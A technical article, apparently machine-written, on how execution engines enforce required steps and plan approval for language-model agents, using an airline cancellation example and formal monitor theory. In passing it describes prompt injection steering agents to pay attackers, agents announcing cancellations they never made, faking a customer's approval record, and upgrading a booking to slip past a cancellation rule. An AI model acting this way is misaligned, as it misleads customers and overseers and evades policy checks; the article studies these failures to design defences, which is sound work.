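# Required Steps and Whole-Plan Approval in Execution Engines for Language-Model Agents

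## What an execution engine controls, and why instructions alone do not enforce a step

A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model chooses actions and other software carries them out. Companies use such agents to handle customer-service requests, edit files, write code and make payments. The model only produces text. To change anything outside the conversation, it writes a tool call, which is a structured request to run a named function with particular arguments, such as a cancellation function with a booking number. The execution engine, which is software outside the model, receives the request and decides whether to run it.

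An execution engine usually runs the model in a loop. The engine sends the model the user's request, the operator's instructions and a list of available tools, and the model responds with a message to the user or a tool call. The engine runs any tool call, appends the result to the text and sends it all back to the model, which picks the next step. The ordered record of calls, arguments and results is the trace. *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (Del Rosario, Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt, 2025) describes the most common version of this loop, ReAct (for "reason and act"), in which the model writes brief reasoning before each action. A ReAct agent adapts quickly to tool results, but it plans only one step ahead, and any result it reads, including one written by an attacker, can change its next action.

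The simplest engine runs every well-formed call. A stricter engine can block a cancellation until a specific check succeeds, or block every call until someone approves the agent's whole plan. Either control can prevent a harmful action, but it can also keep the agent from finishing a harmless task.

### A cancellation with three demands

Suppose a customer asks an airline's agent to cancel a reservation, and the airline requires three steps. Before cancelling, the agent must check that the customer has not already flown any flight on the booking, and it must describe the proposed changes and get the customer's approval. After cancelling, it must read the record back from the database to confirm that the change took effect.

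The flown-status check comes from He, Desai and colleagues (2026), whose system, *Soteria*, checks agents' plans and tool calls against formal rules. They state it as a condition on the trace. Every call that cancels a reservation must come after a call to the flown-status tool, on the same reservation, whose result confirms that no flight has taken place. This condition and the customer's approval are both precedence rules, meaning that one action may run only if another has already succeeded.

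The read-back is a follow-up rule that requires a read at some point after the cancellation has run. He and colleagues enforce this pattern on file-editing tasks, where the agent must reread a file after writing to it, and the airline example is adapted from theirs. The rule is useful because agents can report a finished task when the database shows otherwise, which *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) calls "false success". In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) found one source of the problem: OpenAI's GPT-5 repeatedly agreed to an action after the customer had confirmed it, then never issued the call. A read-back rule that starts only when a cancellation runs would miss that failure, since no cancellation ran. To catch it, the engine would have to require the read before the agent may announce success.

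### Where a rule can live

The airline can put a rule in the prompt, in the engine or in the tool.

A rule given as an instruction in the model's prompt takes almost no effort to write, and it can cover matters that no program can test, such as whether a customer's reason for cancelling is medical. But the model can break the rule by overlooking or misreading it. An outsider can also cause the model to break it through prompt injection, which means planting text in an email, web page or file so that the model takes it for an instruction.

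A rule in the engine is code that compares each proposed call with the trace. The model can still propose a premature cancellation, but the engine won't run it. Enforcement now depends on the people who build the system. They may encode the policy wrongly (He and colleagues had to correct some of their own rules and add missing ones while auditing their results), or they may leave the agent a route to the database that bypasses the engine. They may also build an engine that eventually lets an unapproved action through. In *The Verifier Tax*, Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026) tested an agent whose checker could reject an action and ask for a revision, up to three attempts per turn, after which the last proposal ran by default. That checker was a language model reading the policy in its own prompt, so its judgments were as fallible as any other model output.

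A rule in the tool applies to every caller, whether agent, clerk or another program. The cancellation function can check the flights' status itself and refuse to cancel. A caller can then break the rule only if the tool's developers made a mistake or the caller has direct access to the database behind the tool. But a tool usually has access only to its own arguments and records, not to the conversation, so it cannot establish that the customer said yes unless the engine supplies proof. It also cannot ensure that anyone reads the record after the tool returns. Of the airline's three requirements, only the flown-status check can easily be enforced inside the tool.

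### Why a prompted rule is only probable

Suppose a prompt contains 20 rules, all 20 apply in every run, and the model follows each of them 98% of the time. If the lapses are independent of one another, the share of runs in which all 20 hold is

0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.67.

About a third of runs break at least one rule, even though the model follows each individual rule almost every time. If it followed each rule 99% of the time, 82% of runs would break no rules. For 99% of runs to break no rules, it would have to follow each one about 99.95% of the time.

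This calculation assumes that lapses are independent. The share of clean runs could range from 60%, if no two lapses shared a run, to 98%, if all the lapses fell in the same few runs. Real policies also contain many rules that do not apply to a given request, which leaves fewer chances for a lapse.

Harada, Yamazaki and colleagues (2025) tested the multiplication in *When Instructions Multiply*, using models mostly from 2024. The models wrote text under as many as ten formatting rules at once, and a program checked each rule. When the researchers multiplied the rates at which a model followed each rule in the presence of the other nine, the product came within 0.02, on average, of the actual share of texts that satisfied all ten. When they used rates from trials with one rule at a time, the error was 0.34, because the rules interfere with each other. In a companion test on code, Claude 3.5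 Sonnet kept to a line-length limit 97% of the time when that was the only style rule, but 2% of the time alongside five others. Newer models may well be less affected, and following formatting rules is different from following a procedure. Still, the 98% in the calculation has to come from a test with the full set of rules in place, because a trial of one rule alone could be badly misleading.

*LLM-as-Code* (Qi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) concludes that a better model makes fewer errors per step but still cannot guarantee that it will follow an instruction, so ordinary program code should control the order of steps. An agent built this way completed 86.8% of the tasks on OSWorld, a benchmark of computer use through a graphical interface, in 15 steps; the best competing agent reached 80.4% with up to 100. These figures measure task completion, not how often a model breaks a rule in its prompt.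 The argument about guarantees is hard to dispute, but whether an operator needs a guarantee or only a low enough error rate depends on the consequences of a lapse.

### Required steps and two kinds of approval

A required step must occur in every run where its condition applies, whatever the model proposes. This protects against skipping the step but does not constrain the rest of the run. For example, an agent could check whether a flight has been flown, as required, and then cancel a booking that the customer wanted to keep.

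In plan-level approval, a person or program decides whether to approve the whole plan before its first action runs. This is meant to prevent a bad combination of steps. For example, an agent moving a customer to a later flight might cancel the current booking before looking for seats. If it finds none, the customer is left without a flight, even though each call was acceptable by itself. Checking calls one at a time comes too late here because, as He and colleagues point out, earlier actions may already have left the agent unable to recover. Approval in advance also helps against planted instructions. Del Rosario and colleagues explain that if the agent finalizes its plan before reading any outside material, a malicious web page cannot add a step, although it can still corrupt the data that an approved step uses.

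For this to work, the plan must explicitly state its steps, their order and their branches. Much of what agent developers call a plan is less explicit. *SoK* (Jiang, Li et al., 2026) defines a plan as a one-time aid to reasoning that nothing can execute without further interpretation. Approving such a plan would leave most of the agent's conduct undecided.

Action-level approval means deciding separately whether to allow each proposed tool call, based on its actual arguments. It is meant to catch individual harmful calls, such as a $4,000 refund when the plan said only "refund the fare". Many systems reserve it for consequential actions. Del Rosario and colleagues recommend that even an agent with a fixed plan pause for a person's consent before making a payment or writing to a live database.

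The customer's approval in the airline example is of this last kind. The agent asks after looking up the reservation, and the customer's answer applies to one cancellation. The engine can also make this question a required step, so that the model cannot skip it.

### The test beds

Much of the experimental evidence on these controls comes from two families of benchmark. In tau-bench (2024), the agent plays a customer-service representative for an airline or a shop. It receives a written policy and tools that read and change a database, and it talks to a simulated customer, which is another language model following a private script. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) keeps those two domains and adds a telecom one, where the simulated customer also has tools and must, for example, switch off airplane mode when the agent asks. It has 50 airline tasks, 115 retail and 114 telecom.

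The main test for airline and retail tasks is whether the final database matches a reference. None of the three steps the airline requires changes the database, because the flown-status check and the read-back only read it, and approval happens in conversation. An agent that skipped all three and cancelled the right booking would pass that test. Individual tasks can also score particular calls or messages, but coverage is uneven. *Veritas* (2026) examined 146 airline and banking tasks and found 33 on which the official checker rejects inaction but accepts at least one near-miss.

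The simulated customers also make mistakes. Barres and colleagues put the customers' error rate in the retail domain at 40%, with critical errors at 12%. Some tasks were faulty too. *MAD-OPD* (2026) used a release of tau²-bench with more than 75 fixes to the airline and retail tasks, and Sierra, the company that maintains the benchmarks, included a broad set of corrections in tau³-bench, which Barres dates to March 2026. Scores from different releases are therefore only roughly comparable.

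*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) contains 97 ordinary tasks in four settings: an office workspace, the messaging service Slack, travel booking and banking. In a typical task, the agent has to pay the bill described in a certain file. In the attack condition, material such as that file contains hidden instructions to do something else, such as send money to the attacker. Pairing every task with every attacker's goal in the same setting gave 629 security cases, and *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) reports more than 900 pairings.

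Debenedetti and colleagues report three figures. Benign utility is the share of tasks the agent solves when there is no attack. Utility under attack is the share of security cases in which it solves the user's task without harmful side effects, and the targeted attack success rate is the share in which the attacker's goal is met. Fixed programs score the results, because planted text that deceives the agent might also deceive a language model acting as judge. The benchmark is still in use; *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) tested 13 models in all four settings. Benign utility is the figure relevant to harmless work, but it gives little evidence about required steps because the programs score outcomes, not adherence to a written procedure.

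### Three measures of a run

A task with no attacker and no harmful request is a benign workflow. Three measures describe how an agent performs on a set of them. Task completion is the share of tasks whose goal the agent reaches, whether or not it broke rules on the way. Conformance is the share of runs that break no stated rule. Compliant success is the share of tasks in which the agent reaches the goal and breaks no rule. Sah and colleagues write this last measure, which they call the safe success rate, as

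(1/n) Σ Rewardᵢ × (1 − Violationᵢ),

where Reward is 1 if run i reached its goal and Violation is 1 if it broke at least one rule. Five invented runs of the airline request show how the measures separate.

| Run | What happened | Goal reached | All rules kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Flown-status check, approval, cancellation, read-back | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | Approval, cancellation, read-back, but no flown-status check | Yes | No |
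| 3 | Engine blocks a cancellation that lacks the check; agent gives up | No | Yes |
| 4 | Check and approval; agent announces a cancellation it never made | No | Yes |
| 5 | Agent cancels the wrong booking without checking or asking | No | No |

Task completion is 40%, conformance 60% and compliant success 20%. Run 3 counts as conformant because the forbidden call never ran. An engine that blocked every call would reach 100% conformance on these requests but cancel nothing, so conformance alone cannot show whether a control is worth having.

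In practice, agents sometimes violate policies they have been instructed to follow. He et al. ran Claude Opus 4.6 on the 50 airline tasks of tau²-bench with the policy in the prompt and no enforcement. It completed 64% of tasks, followed the policy in 82% and did both in 52%, so six of its 32 completed tasks involved a violation. Cao et al. found a wider gap on the original tau-bench. Across three models and two domains, between 27% and 78% of the successes that the benchmark counted involved a breach of procedure, and GPT-5's airline score fell from 0.60 to 0.44 once they required compliance. Their broader standard also covered what the agent told the customer, and they used GPT-5 as the judge. When they reviewed all 131 suspect airline runs by hand, they upheld about 94 to 95% of its verdicts.

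## Theory: which requirements can be guaranteed, and when enforcement should cost task completion

An engine can judge a proposed tool call only by the call itself and the trace so far, and it doesn't know what the model will propose next. This limits which rules the engine can guarantee. Computer scientists worked out these limits for ordinary programs long before language-model agents existed.

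### Safety and liveness

The theory classifies rules by how a run can break them. A safety property requires that some bad event never happen. Any violation occurs within a finite number of steps, and nothing the agent does later can repair it. "Never cancel a reservation without a successful flown-status check" is a safety property because checking the status afterward does not repair an unchecked cancellation.

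A liveness property requires something to happen eventually. *Edit Automata* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2003) defines it as a property for which every finite sequence of actions has some continuation that satisfies the property. "After every cancellation, read the record back" is a liveness property because an agent that has not yet read the record could still do so at its next step.

"Safety" is a technical term here and does not refer to harm. For example, a rule that an agent must eventually warn a customer of danger is a liveness property.

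Some rules combine the two. Ligatti and colleagues give the example of a program that must release a resource within ten steps of acquiring it. The program can still comply after eight steps without a release, but not after eleven.

### What a monitor can enforce by halting a run

Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), analysed monitors that watch a program's steps and halt it when the next step would violate a policy. He proved that such monitors can enforce only safety properties. When a trace breaks a rule but a later step would repair it, the monitor cannot determine whether the program will take that step or stop first. Allowing the trace means the run may end in violation, but preventing it also rules out the longer run that would have complied.

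Schneider described the enforceable policies with security automata, which are machines that change state as the program acts. For the flown-status rule, each reservation needs two states, "unchecked" and "cleared". A reservation starts as unchecked, where the automaton has no transition for a cancellation, so the engine blocks it. A flown-status call that finds no flown flights moves the reservation to cleared, where the automaton allows cancellation. Several automata can run side by side, in which case a call runs only if all of them allow it.

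His example from commerce shows why follow-up rules are harder. Once a customer has paid, an automaton can stop the seller from doing anything except provide the service, but it cannot guarantee the service because the seller may do nothing. Similarly, an engine can refuse every call after a cancellation except the read-back, but the model may never propose the read-back.

Adding a deadline does not guarantee that the read-back happens. If the rule allows ten more steps before the read-back, the engine can prevent a violation by halting the agent before the eleventh, but the read-back still never happens. If the rule allows five minutes, halting the agent does not prevent the violation, because the clock keeps running. Schneider uses the time-limit case to show that monitors cannot enforce every safety property.

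### What holding back and inserting actions adds

Ligatti and colleagues studied edit automata, which are monitors that can suppress an action or insert a new one as well as halt the run. They judged a monitor on soundness (everything it lets through obeys the rule) and transparency (it preserves the meaning of runs that already obey the rule).

Which properties a monitor can enforce depends on whether it may delay actions. If it must pass on each valid action before considering the next, and the program may attempt any sequence of actions, it can enforce only safety properties, even if it can suppress and insert actions. If it may delay actions, a monitor with those powers, called an edit automaton, can enforce any property of finite runs that a program can check. It holds back every action until the whole sequence complies, then releases the sequence at once. In an example from Ligatti,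 Bauer and Walker, a customer at a market takes apples and must pay for them. The automaton holds back the taking until the payment arrives, then lets both through. Their later paper, *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (2005), extends the analysis to runs that may never end. For these runs, edit automata can enforce every safety property, with one trivial exception, but only some liveness properties.

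An agent's engine can seldom use this method, because the model usually waits for the result of one call before it proposes the next, and a cancellation that the engine is holding back has no result to return. The read-back also cannot confirm a change that has not yet been made. Ligatti and colleagues recommend the stricter standard, which allows no delays, for interactive programs that need a returned value before they can continue.

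Insertion is more useful. Ligatti and colleagues give the example of a passenger on a San Francisco cable car, who must show a ticket to the driver or the conductor, before or after boarding. The monitor can insert a showing of the ticket whenever someone boards, because showing it twice does no harm. Reading a database record twice is also harmless, so the engine can run the read-back itself after every cancellation, whether or not the model also asks for it. But the engine cannot supply the customer's approval. Ligatti and colleagues note that a monitor cannot insert an action that depends on something it cannot produce, such as a password, and a customer's consent is similar.

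Ligatti and colleagues show that even a monitor that can only halt execution may let a temporary violation pass if it can establish that later actions will always correct it. A plan can provide some of the information needed to establish this. In He and colleagues' system, Soteria, a program checks the plan before execution to confirm that every path to successful completion contains the required follow-up. The model can still depart from the plan or stop partway through it.

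### The two rules as formulas

Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, give a small language for rules of both types and translate it into first-order logic. In a simplified version of their notation, Tₜ is the tool called at position t in the trace, xₜ is the reservation number passed to it, and yₜ is its result. The flown-status rule is then

∀t [ Tₜ = cancel ⇒ ∃s < t ( Tₛ = flown-check ∧ xₛ = xₜ ∧ yₛ = "none flown" ) ].

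Here ∀ means "for every" and ∃ means "there is some". When the model proposes a cancellation, all the earlier positions are already in the trace, so the engine can decide at once whether the formula holds. The read-back rule differs mainly in the direction of time:

∀t [ Tₜ = cancel ⇒ ∃s > t ( Tₛ = read ∧ xₛ = xₜ ) ].

When the model proposes the cancellation, the rest of the trace does not exist yet. Kamath and colleagues count a trace as compliant if some continuation would satisfy the rule, so the cancellation goes ahead. If the model tries to finish with a required follow-up still outstanding, the run ends in an error state. Their theorem that complete runs comply covers only runs that end in the safe state. Their follow-up rules also cannot refer to the result of the later call, so a rule that requires the agent to read the record cannot also require the record to show a cancellation.

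An engine can avoid both limits by treating the announcement of success as an action and putting a precedence rule on it:

∀t [ Tₜ = announce ⇒ ∃s < t ( Tₛ = read ∧ xₛ = xₜ ∧ yₛ = "cancelled" ) ].

This is a safety property, so the engine can guarantee it by blocking. The engine must be able to recognise an announcement of success, which is easiest if the agent has to call a "finish" tool instead of announcing it in free text.

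The rule guarantees that no false announcement goes out, but not that the read-back happens. If the agent crashes just after the cancellation, reaches its step limit or loses contact with the customer, it makes no announcement and the record goes unread. A crash can also interrupt an engine that runs the read-back itself, but that engine can save the pending read to disk before it cancels and do the read when it restarts.

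### What the guarantee assumes

The guarantee for precedence rules holds only under three conditions. First, every route to the effect must pass through the engine. Schneider warns that a program may have many ways to send a message, some deep inside the system, and that a rule about sending must cover all of them. If an airline's rule names only the cancellation tool, an agent could get around it with a second tool that changes a booking's status. Withholding database credentials from the agent closes some of these routes. Second, the engine must block the action if a check times out. Third, the agent must be unable to alter the engine's code or records.

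A second condition is that the formula matches the intended policy. The flown-status formula above accepts a check made at any earlier time, so an agent could check the status in the morning and cancel the reservation in the evening, after the first flight had left. Without xₛ = xₜ, a check on one reservation would allow the agent to cancel another. Errors can also make a rule too strict, in the extreme case forbidding every run. As Schneider points out, a stricter rule still prevents everything the intended rule prevents, but it may also forbid acceptable runs.

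It is unclear how well language models can write such rules. *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, a survey by Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026), cites a benchmark on which only 24.8% to 34.2% of models' translations into a formal planning language had the right meaning. Kamath and colleagues had a better result when Claude Sonnet 4.5 translated a retail policy into their own rule language. An agent got the same score under the model's rules as under handwritten ones, although the model had added some unnecessary checks. However, this test covered only one policy, and it could reveal only the errors that its tasks triggered.

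The last condition is that the agent actually performs the required step and doesn't just record it. The model cannot invent the flown-status result, which comes from the airline's database, but it can falsely record approval. In the experiments by Kamath and colleagues, the agent had a tool called "action_confirmed", which only records in the trace that the customer has approved. If the model called it without asking the customer, the formula would still hold. A confirmation button that sends the customer's answer straight to the engine would provide stronger evidence of approval.

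An agent can also satisfy the letter of a rule by changing the facts the rule checks. He et al. describe an unguarded agent, running on GPT-5.4-mini, that upgraded a reservation to business class to make it eligible for cancellation, a workaround that they say the policy does not permit. A rule that checked only the cabin class at the moment of cancellation would have allowed the cancellation.

### When enforcement lowers task completion

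A sound and transparent engine stops every violation and leaves compliant runs alone. These properties don't specify what happens to a run after the engine blocks an action, yet this determines the effect on completion. Schneider considered a monitor that notifies the program of a violation, so that it can try another step, instead of halting it. He found that this does not enlarge the set of enforceable policies. It matters a great deal for an agent's completion rate, though, because a run may still reach its goal after a notification but not after a halt.

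Take a set of N ordinary tasks and suppose that, without enforcement, C runs reach the goal and break no rule. Another V runs break a rule, and Vs of those reach the goal anyway. Task completion is then

(C + Vs) / N.

Now the engine blocks the first violation in each of the V runs. Let r be the share of blocked runs that recover, meaning that they go on to reach the goal within the rules. If the engine never blocks a compliant action, the C good runs proceed as before, and completion becomes

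(C + rV) / N.

The difference is (rV − Vs) / N, so enforcement raises completion only if

r > Vs / V.

The right-hand side, Vs / V, is the share of rule-breaking runs that would have succeeded without enforcement. If most violating runs fail, this share is low, and even modest recovery is enough for enforcement to raise completion. If every violating run reaches its goal, r would have to exceed 1, so enforcement can at best leave completion unchanged.

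Suppose that out of 100 runs, 40 complete the task within the rules (C), 30 break a rule (V), and 20 of those 30 still complete the task (Vs). The other 30 break no rule but fail. Completion without enforcement is 60%, and the break-even recovery rate is 20/30, or two-thirds. If only half the blocked runs recover, completion falls to 55%, and an operator who tracked only completion would conclude that the control had made the agent worse. But compliant success rises from 40% to 55%, because every completed run now follows the rules.

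False blocks add to the cost. Suppose the engine wrongly blocks F of the C good runs, and a share q of those still reach the goal. Enforcement then raises completion only if

r > (Vs + F(1 − q)) / V.

With six false blocks, half of which the agent overcomes, three good runs are lost and the break-even rate rises from 67% to 77%.

| Share of blocked violations that recover | Completion, no false blocks | Completion, six false blocks |
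|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 37% |
| One-third | 50% | 47% |
| Two-thirds | 60% | 57% |
| Nine-tenths | 67% | 64% |

Every figure in the table is also the compliant success rate, which was 40% before enforcement. Compliant success cannot fall if there are no false blocks. If false blocks cause three good runs to fail, it falls when fewer than a tenth of the blocked violating runs recover. If false blocks caused more than ten good runs to fail, task completion would fall even if every blocked violating run recovered.

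The break-even rate can be calculated from runs without enforcement. In He and colleagues' airline runs of this kind, Claude Opus 4.6 completed the task in 6 of the 9 runs that broke a rule, so its break-even rate is again two-thirds. For GPT-5.4-mini, the rate is 7 of 18, or 39%. These samples are small, and they show only how much recovery enforcement would need to break even. Measuring actual recovery rates requires experiments with the engine switched on.

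Recovery should depend on why the engine blocked the call. An agent that skipped the flown-status check can run it and try again if the engine returns the reason for the refusal. But if the agent has already given up the customer's seat, it may have no way left to reach the goal without breaking a rule.

### The cost of planning before observing

Whole-plan approval has another drawback, even if the agent would never have broken a rule. The plan must include a branch for everything the agent might find out that would change what it should do, whereas an agent that acts one step at a time doesn't need to write these branches in advance.

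Cancelling a reservation suits a branching plan. The agent looks up the booking, checks whether any flight has been flown and works out how long ago the customer booked. Suppose the airline allows cancellation within 24 hours of booking, for business class, or for insured customers with a valid reason. Each condition has only a few possible outcomes, and every branch ends in a cancellation or a refusal. The plan can therefore include a check on the booking date before the agent has looked it up.

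The number of branches can still grow quickly. Ten yes-or-no findings have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, although branches can rejoin where the remaining steps are the same. Open-ended repetition is also difficult, because plans in the design by He and colleagues can repeat a step over a list but cannot loop back to an earlier step. This rules out instructions like "keep trying later dates until a seat turns up". The planner would have to limit the dates in advance.

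Other tasks have no workable list of branches. Suppose a customer says, "Read the hotel's email and do whatever it asks, so that I don't lose my room." The hotel might want a deposit, a new arrival time, a copy of a passport or a form on another company's website. The agent can't know which actions it needs until it reads the email. The planner could add a general branch such as "carry out the request", but approving that branch would mean approving almost any action.

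If the engine stops a run whenever the plan has no suitable branch, and 15% of customers' cases fall outside the plan, the agent can complete at most 85% of cases, however capable the model is. Strict adherence can also block harmless actions. He and colleagues give the example of a customer who asks to cancel one reservation and look up another. Soteria's strict mode blocks the lookup because the approved plan has no such step at that point, even though the lookup breaks no rule. This counts as a false block in the calculation above.

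The usual way to reduce this loss is for the agent to plan again once it has more information. Soteria makes a new plan at each turn of a conversation, which is why it costs more on customer-service tasks than the other systems in He and colleagues' comparison. In the hotel example, a first plan could end with reading the email and a second could cover the reply. The customer would then have to approve two plans, and the agent would write the second after reading a message that might contain planted instructions.

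## How engines make a step impossible to skip

An engine can guarantee a precedence rule by blocking calls, and it can itself run a harmless follow-up, such as the read-back. Working systems do this in three ways, which differ in how they choose the next action. In some, a fixed program chooses it and calls the model when needed. In others, the model chooses freely and a runtime monitor checks every call. In a third group, a state machine offers the model only the actions that the rules currently permit.

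### A program that owns the sequence

The most direct way to ensure that a step happens is to take the decision away from the model. The airline's programmers write the cancellation procedure as ordinary code, which calls the model only where the work needs language or judgment:

```
booking = look_up(reservation)
reason  = model("Which listed reason does this message give?", message)
if not cancellable(booking, reason):            refuse and explain
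if flown_status(reservation) != "none flown":   hand over to staff
if ask_customer(booking) != "yes":              stop
cancel(reservation)
if read(reservation).status != "cancelled":     alert staff
else:                                           confirm to customer
```

Here the model only classifies the customer's reason and cannot call the cancellation tool. The program calls that tool only after the flown-status check and a "yes" from the customer. It collects that answer directly, so the model cannot record an approval that the customer never gave.

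*Blueprint First, Model Second* (Qiu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes the Source Code Agent, a system of this type built at Alibaba. An expert writes the procedure as a program, called an execution blueprint, and an engine runs it in an isolated environment. The blueprint determines when to call the model and what format its answer must have, and the model works out how to do the sub-task. Programmers can add a check after each model call to keep malformed answers from reaching the next step.

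One of their blueprints diagnoses Java servers that run out of memory. The diagnosis needs a copy of the server's memory, but making the copy briefly freezes the server, so engineers must first take it out of the pool that handles live traffic. The engine will not start the copy until the server has left the pool, a precedence rule with the same form as the flown-status rule. The model only explains the likely cause and suggests a remedy, and an engineer reviews its draft.

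In *LLM-as-Code*, Qi and colleagues argue for this division of labour in general. In one of their examples, an agent has to fetch eight web pages, summarise each and write a report. A model that controls the loop may fetch one page twice, miss another or stop early, whereas a loop in a program runs exactly eight times. They add that two common remedies are not enough. Software can force the model's output into a valid format, but a well-formed call can still skip a step. The model can write a plan first, but the engine will execute that plan even if it lacks a required check.

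The guarantee covers the order of the steps, but not the quality of the model's answers. If the model wrongly classifies a change of plans as a medical emergency, the program may run every required step and still cancel a booking against the policy.

### Replaying a stored blueprint

In *Separating Intelligence from Execution*, Parmar (2026) removes the model from execution altogether. His workflow engine uses the Model Context Protocol, a standard interface through which agents find and call tools. A model explores the available tools once and writes a blueprint, here a structured text file listing the calls to make. A single command then replays those calls without the model. The main purpose is to save money on routine jobs, where an agent would otherwise work out every call again on each run. Parmar used the engine to copy the state of a production computing cluster into a database in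 67 steps.

A blueprint can call a tool, loop over a list, run branches in parallel, pass one step's result to the next or collect results into a batch. It has no "if". Parmar left conditions out deliberately, partly because he thinks that branching needs an agent's reasoning. A blueprint for the airline might therefore contain these calls:

```
1. flown_status(reservation)
2. cancel(reservation)
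3. read(reservation)
```

As long as no call fails, every run includes the check. But the engine cancels the booking whether the check returns "none flown" or "one flight flown", so the check doesn't prevent a wrong cancellation. The airline could fix this by making the flown-status tool return an error for a flown booking and setting the blueprint to stop at the first error. An engine has to enforce both that a required step runs and that what happens next depends on its result.

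### A monitor that checks every call

A runtime monitor leaves the choice of action to the model. In Agent-C, the system that Kamath and colleagues built, the main tool for stating precedence is the "before" rule. It has four parts: the action it restricts, a condition for when the restriction applies, the earlier action it requires, and a condition on that earlier action. Two such rules cover the steps that must precede a cancellation:

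```
before( cancel(id = r),                 always,
        flown_status(id = s),           s == r and output == "none flown" )
and
before( cancel(id = r),                 always,
        approved(action = a, id = s),   a == "cancel" and s == r )
```

These follow the pattern of a rule that Kamath and colleagues wrote for cancelling shop orders. Before the agent can cancel an order, it must have identified the customer, the order must belong to that customer and still be pending, and the trace must record that the customer approved cancelling that order.

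Agent-C translates the rules and the trace into logical formulas and passes them to Z3, a program that determines whether a set of formulas can all be true at once. Suppose the trace contains only a booking lookup, and the model proposes a cancellation. In the trace formula, the first call is the lookup and the second is the cancellation. The rule requires a successful flown-status check before the cancellation. The two formulas cannot both be true, so Z3 returns "unsatisfiable" and the engine rejects the call. If the model runs the check successfully and then proposes the cancellation again, the formulas are consistent and this rule no longer blocks the cancellation.

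When a call breaks a rule, the engine asks the model for another one:

```
repeat up to the limit:
    call = next proposal from the model
    if rules + trace + call are satisfiable:
        run the call and leave the loop
if no call ran:
    give the model an error message
```

How the engine gets another proposal depends on its access to the model. With an open-weight model, which the operator can run on its own machines, the engine can read the probability of each possible next piece of text. It generates the tool's name, then the arguments, and backs up to redo any argument of the wrong type. It then checks the complete call with Z3 and, if there is a conflict, backs up to the tool's name and generates again. With a closed model that the operator reaches over the internet, the engine has to discard the whole call and resend the prompt. On one small model, backing up instead of starting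 over reduced the amount of text generated by 40% on retail tasks and 54% on airline tasks.

If every attempt fails, the engine substitutes a call that changes nothing and adds an error message to the model's next prompt. In one test, a customer gave an order number and asked to exchange two kettles. The model, Qwen3-8B, tried to open the order before identifying the customer, and Agent-C rejected the call. The model then looked the customer up by name and postcode and completed the exchange. An engine that ended the run at the first violation would have failed this task.

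A rule can also refer to facts outside the trace. Tool developers supply small read-only functions, and Agent-C runs the relevant ones just before it decides whether to allow a call. In the shop, one function compares the payment method proposed for a refund with the one the customer originally used. The airline can require that no flight has been flown at the moment of the proposed cancellation. The engine checks this itself, so the agent can't skip the check or rely on an outdated result.

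A short gap remains between the state check and the cancellation. Kamath and colleagues assume that no other process changes the data during that gap. An airline that couldn't assume this would need a cancellation tool that checks and cancels in a single database transaction.

AgentSpec, an earlier framework by Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), uses simpler rules, each with a trigger, one or more predicates and an enforcement action. In the airline example, the trigger would be a proposed cancellation, the predicate would be true if no flown-status check had succeeded, and the enforcement action would reject the call. For a simple precedence requirement like this, correct AgentSpec and Agent-C rules should allow and reject the same calls.

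Kamath and colleagues argue that AgentSpec's rules cannot refer to the data behind the tools, and that AgentSpec offers no proof that the rules are enforced. In one of their tests, an agent running under AgentSpec identified the customer correctly, then tried to open someone else's order. But Kamath and colleagues wrote the AgentSpec rules themselves for a comparison with their own system, so the problem may be partly due to those rules.

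### A state machine that narrows the choice

A state machine gives the model a different list of tools at each stage. For the cancellation, it might look like this:

```
BOOKING FOUND   offer: flown_status, hand_over
                "none flown" -> CLEARED;   otherwise -> STAFF
CLEARED         offer: ask_customer, hand_over
                "yes" -> APPROVED;         "no" -> CLOSED
APPROVED        offer: cancel, hand_over
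                success -> CANCELLED;      error -> STAFF
CANCELLED       engine reads the record back
                "cancelled" -> CONFIRMED;  otherwise -> STAFF
```

This is close to Schneider's security automaton. A monitor based on that automaton lets the model propose a premature cancellation and then blocks it. Here, the cancellation tool is not on the model's list until the customer has approved, which should save some wasted proposals. The engine still has to reject any call that is not on the list, because a model can write the name of a tool that it saw earlier in the conversation. Without that check, the model could ignore the list as it could any other instruction.

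StateFlow (2024) is an early agent framework built on this idea. Either fixed rules or the model's decisions trigger each move between states. In LangGraph, a widely used programming library, the developer declares a graph of steps and connections before the run, with model calls inside the steps. According to Qi and colleagues, all the steps read and write one shared record of the task. LangGraph also saves checkpoints, so a run that crashes before the read-back can resume and complete the read-back.

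*Workflow as Knowledge* (Quinto, Rozzi and Zanitti, 2026) is a conceptual proposal with no implementation. In it, the model fills slots that the workflow declares and cannot add a transition, but its answers can influence which declared branch the engine takes. The model can therefore misjudge a case in a state machine just as it can in a fixed program, for example by accepting the wrong reason for a cancellation.

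State machines can also need too many states to be practical when a conversation covers several matters. Suppose a customer has three reservations, each in one of five stages. A single machine for the whole conversation would need 5³ = 125 states. A developer can avoid this by running a separate five-state machine for each reservation, as long as no rule links the reservations.

### Who writes the rules, and what they leave out

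| Design | What it guarantees | Who writes the rules | Case that nobody foresaw | Repeated failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source Code Agent | Steps run in the coded order | An expert, with a model's help | Stops at a named step, or goes to a person | Stops |
| Parmar's workflow engine | Calls follow the stored file, unless the operator lets it skip failures | A model, once | Needs a new blueprint | Stops, retries or skips the step, as configured |
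| Agent-C | No call breaks a "before" rule | An expert or a model | Model may try anything the rules allow | Model gets an error message; forbidden call never runs |
| State machine | No move outside the declared transitions | A developer | Only the exits the developer provided | Depends on the developer |

Writing a fixed program takes relatively little work. The blueprints of Qiu and colleagues range from 87 lines of code for approving staff leave to 332 for the Java diagnosis. People and models wrote 53 workflows together, and more than 90% passed a trial task and a reviewer's inspection within five rounds of dialogue. Most of the rest either needed a control structure that the engine lacked or rested on contradictory business rules, which the owner of the rules had to reconcile before anyone could write the program. A prompt would have hidden the contradiction and left the model to settle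 it differently from run to run.

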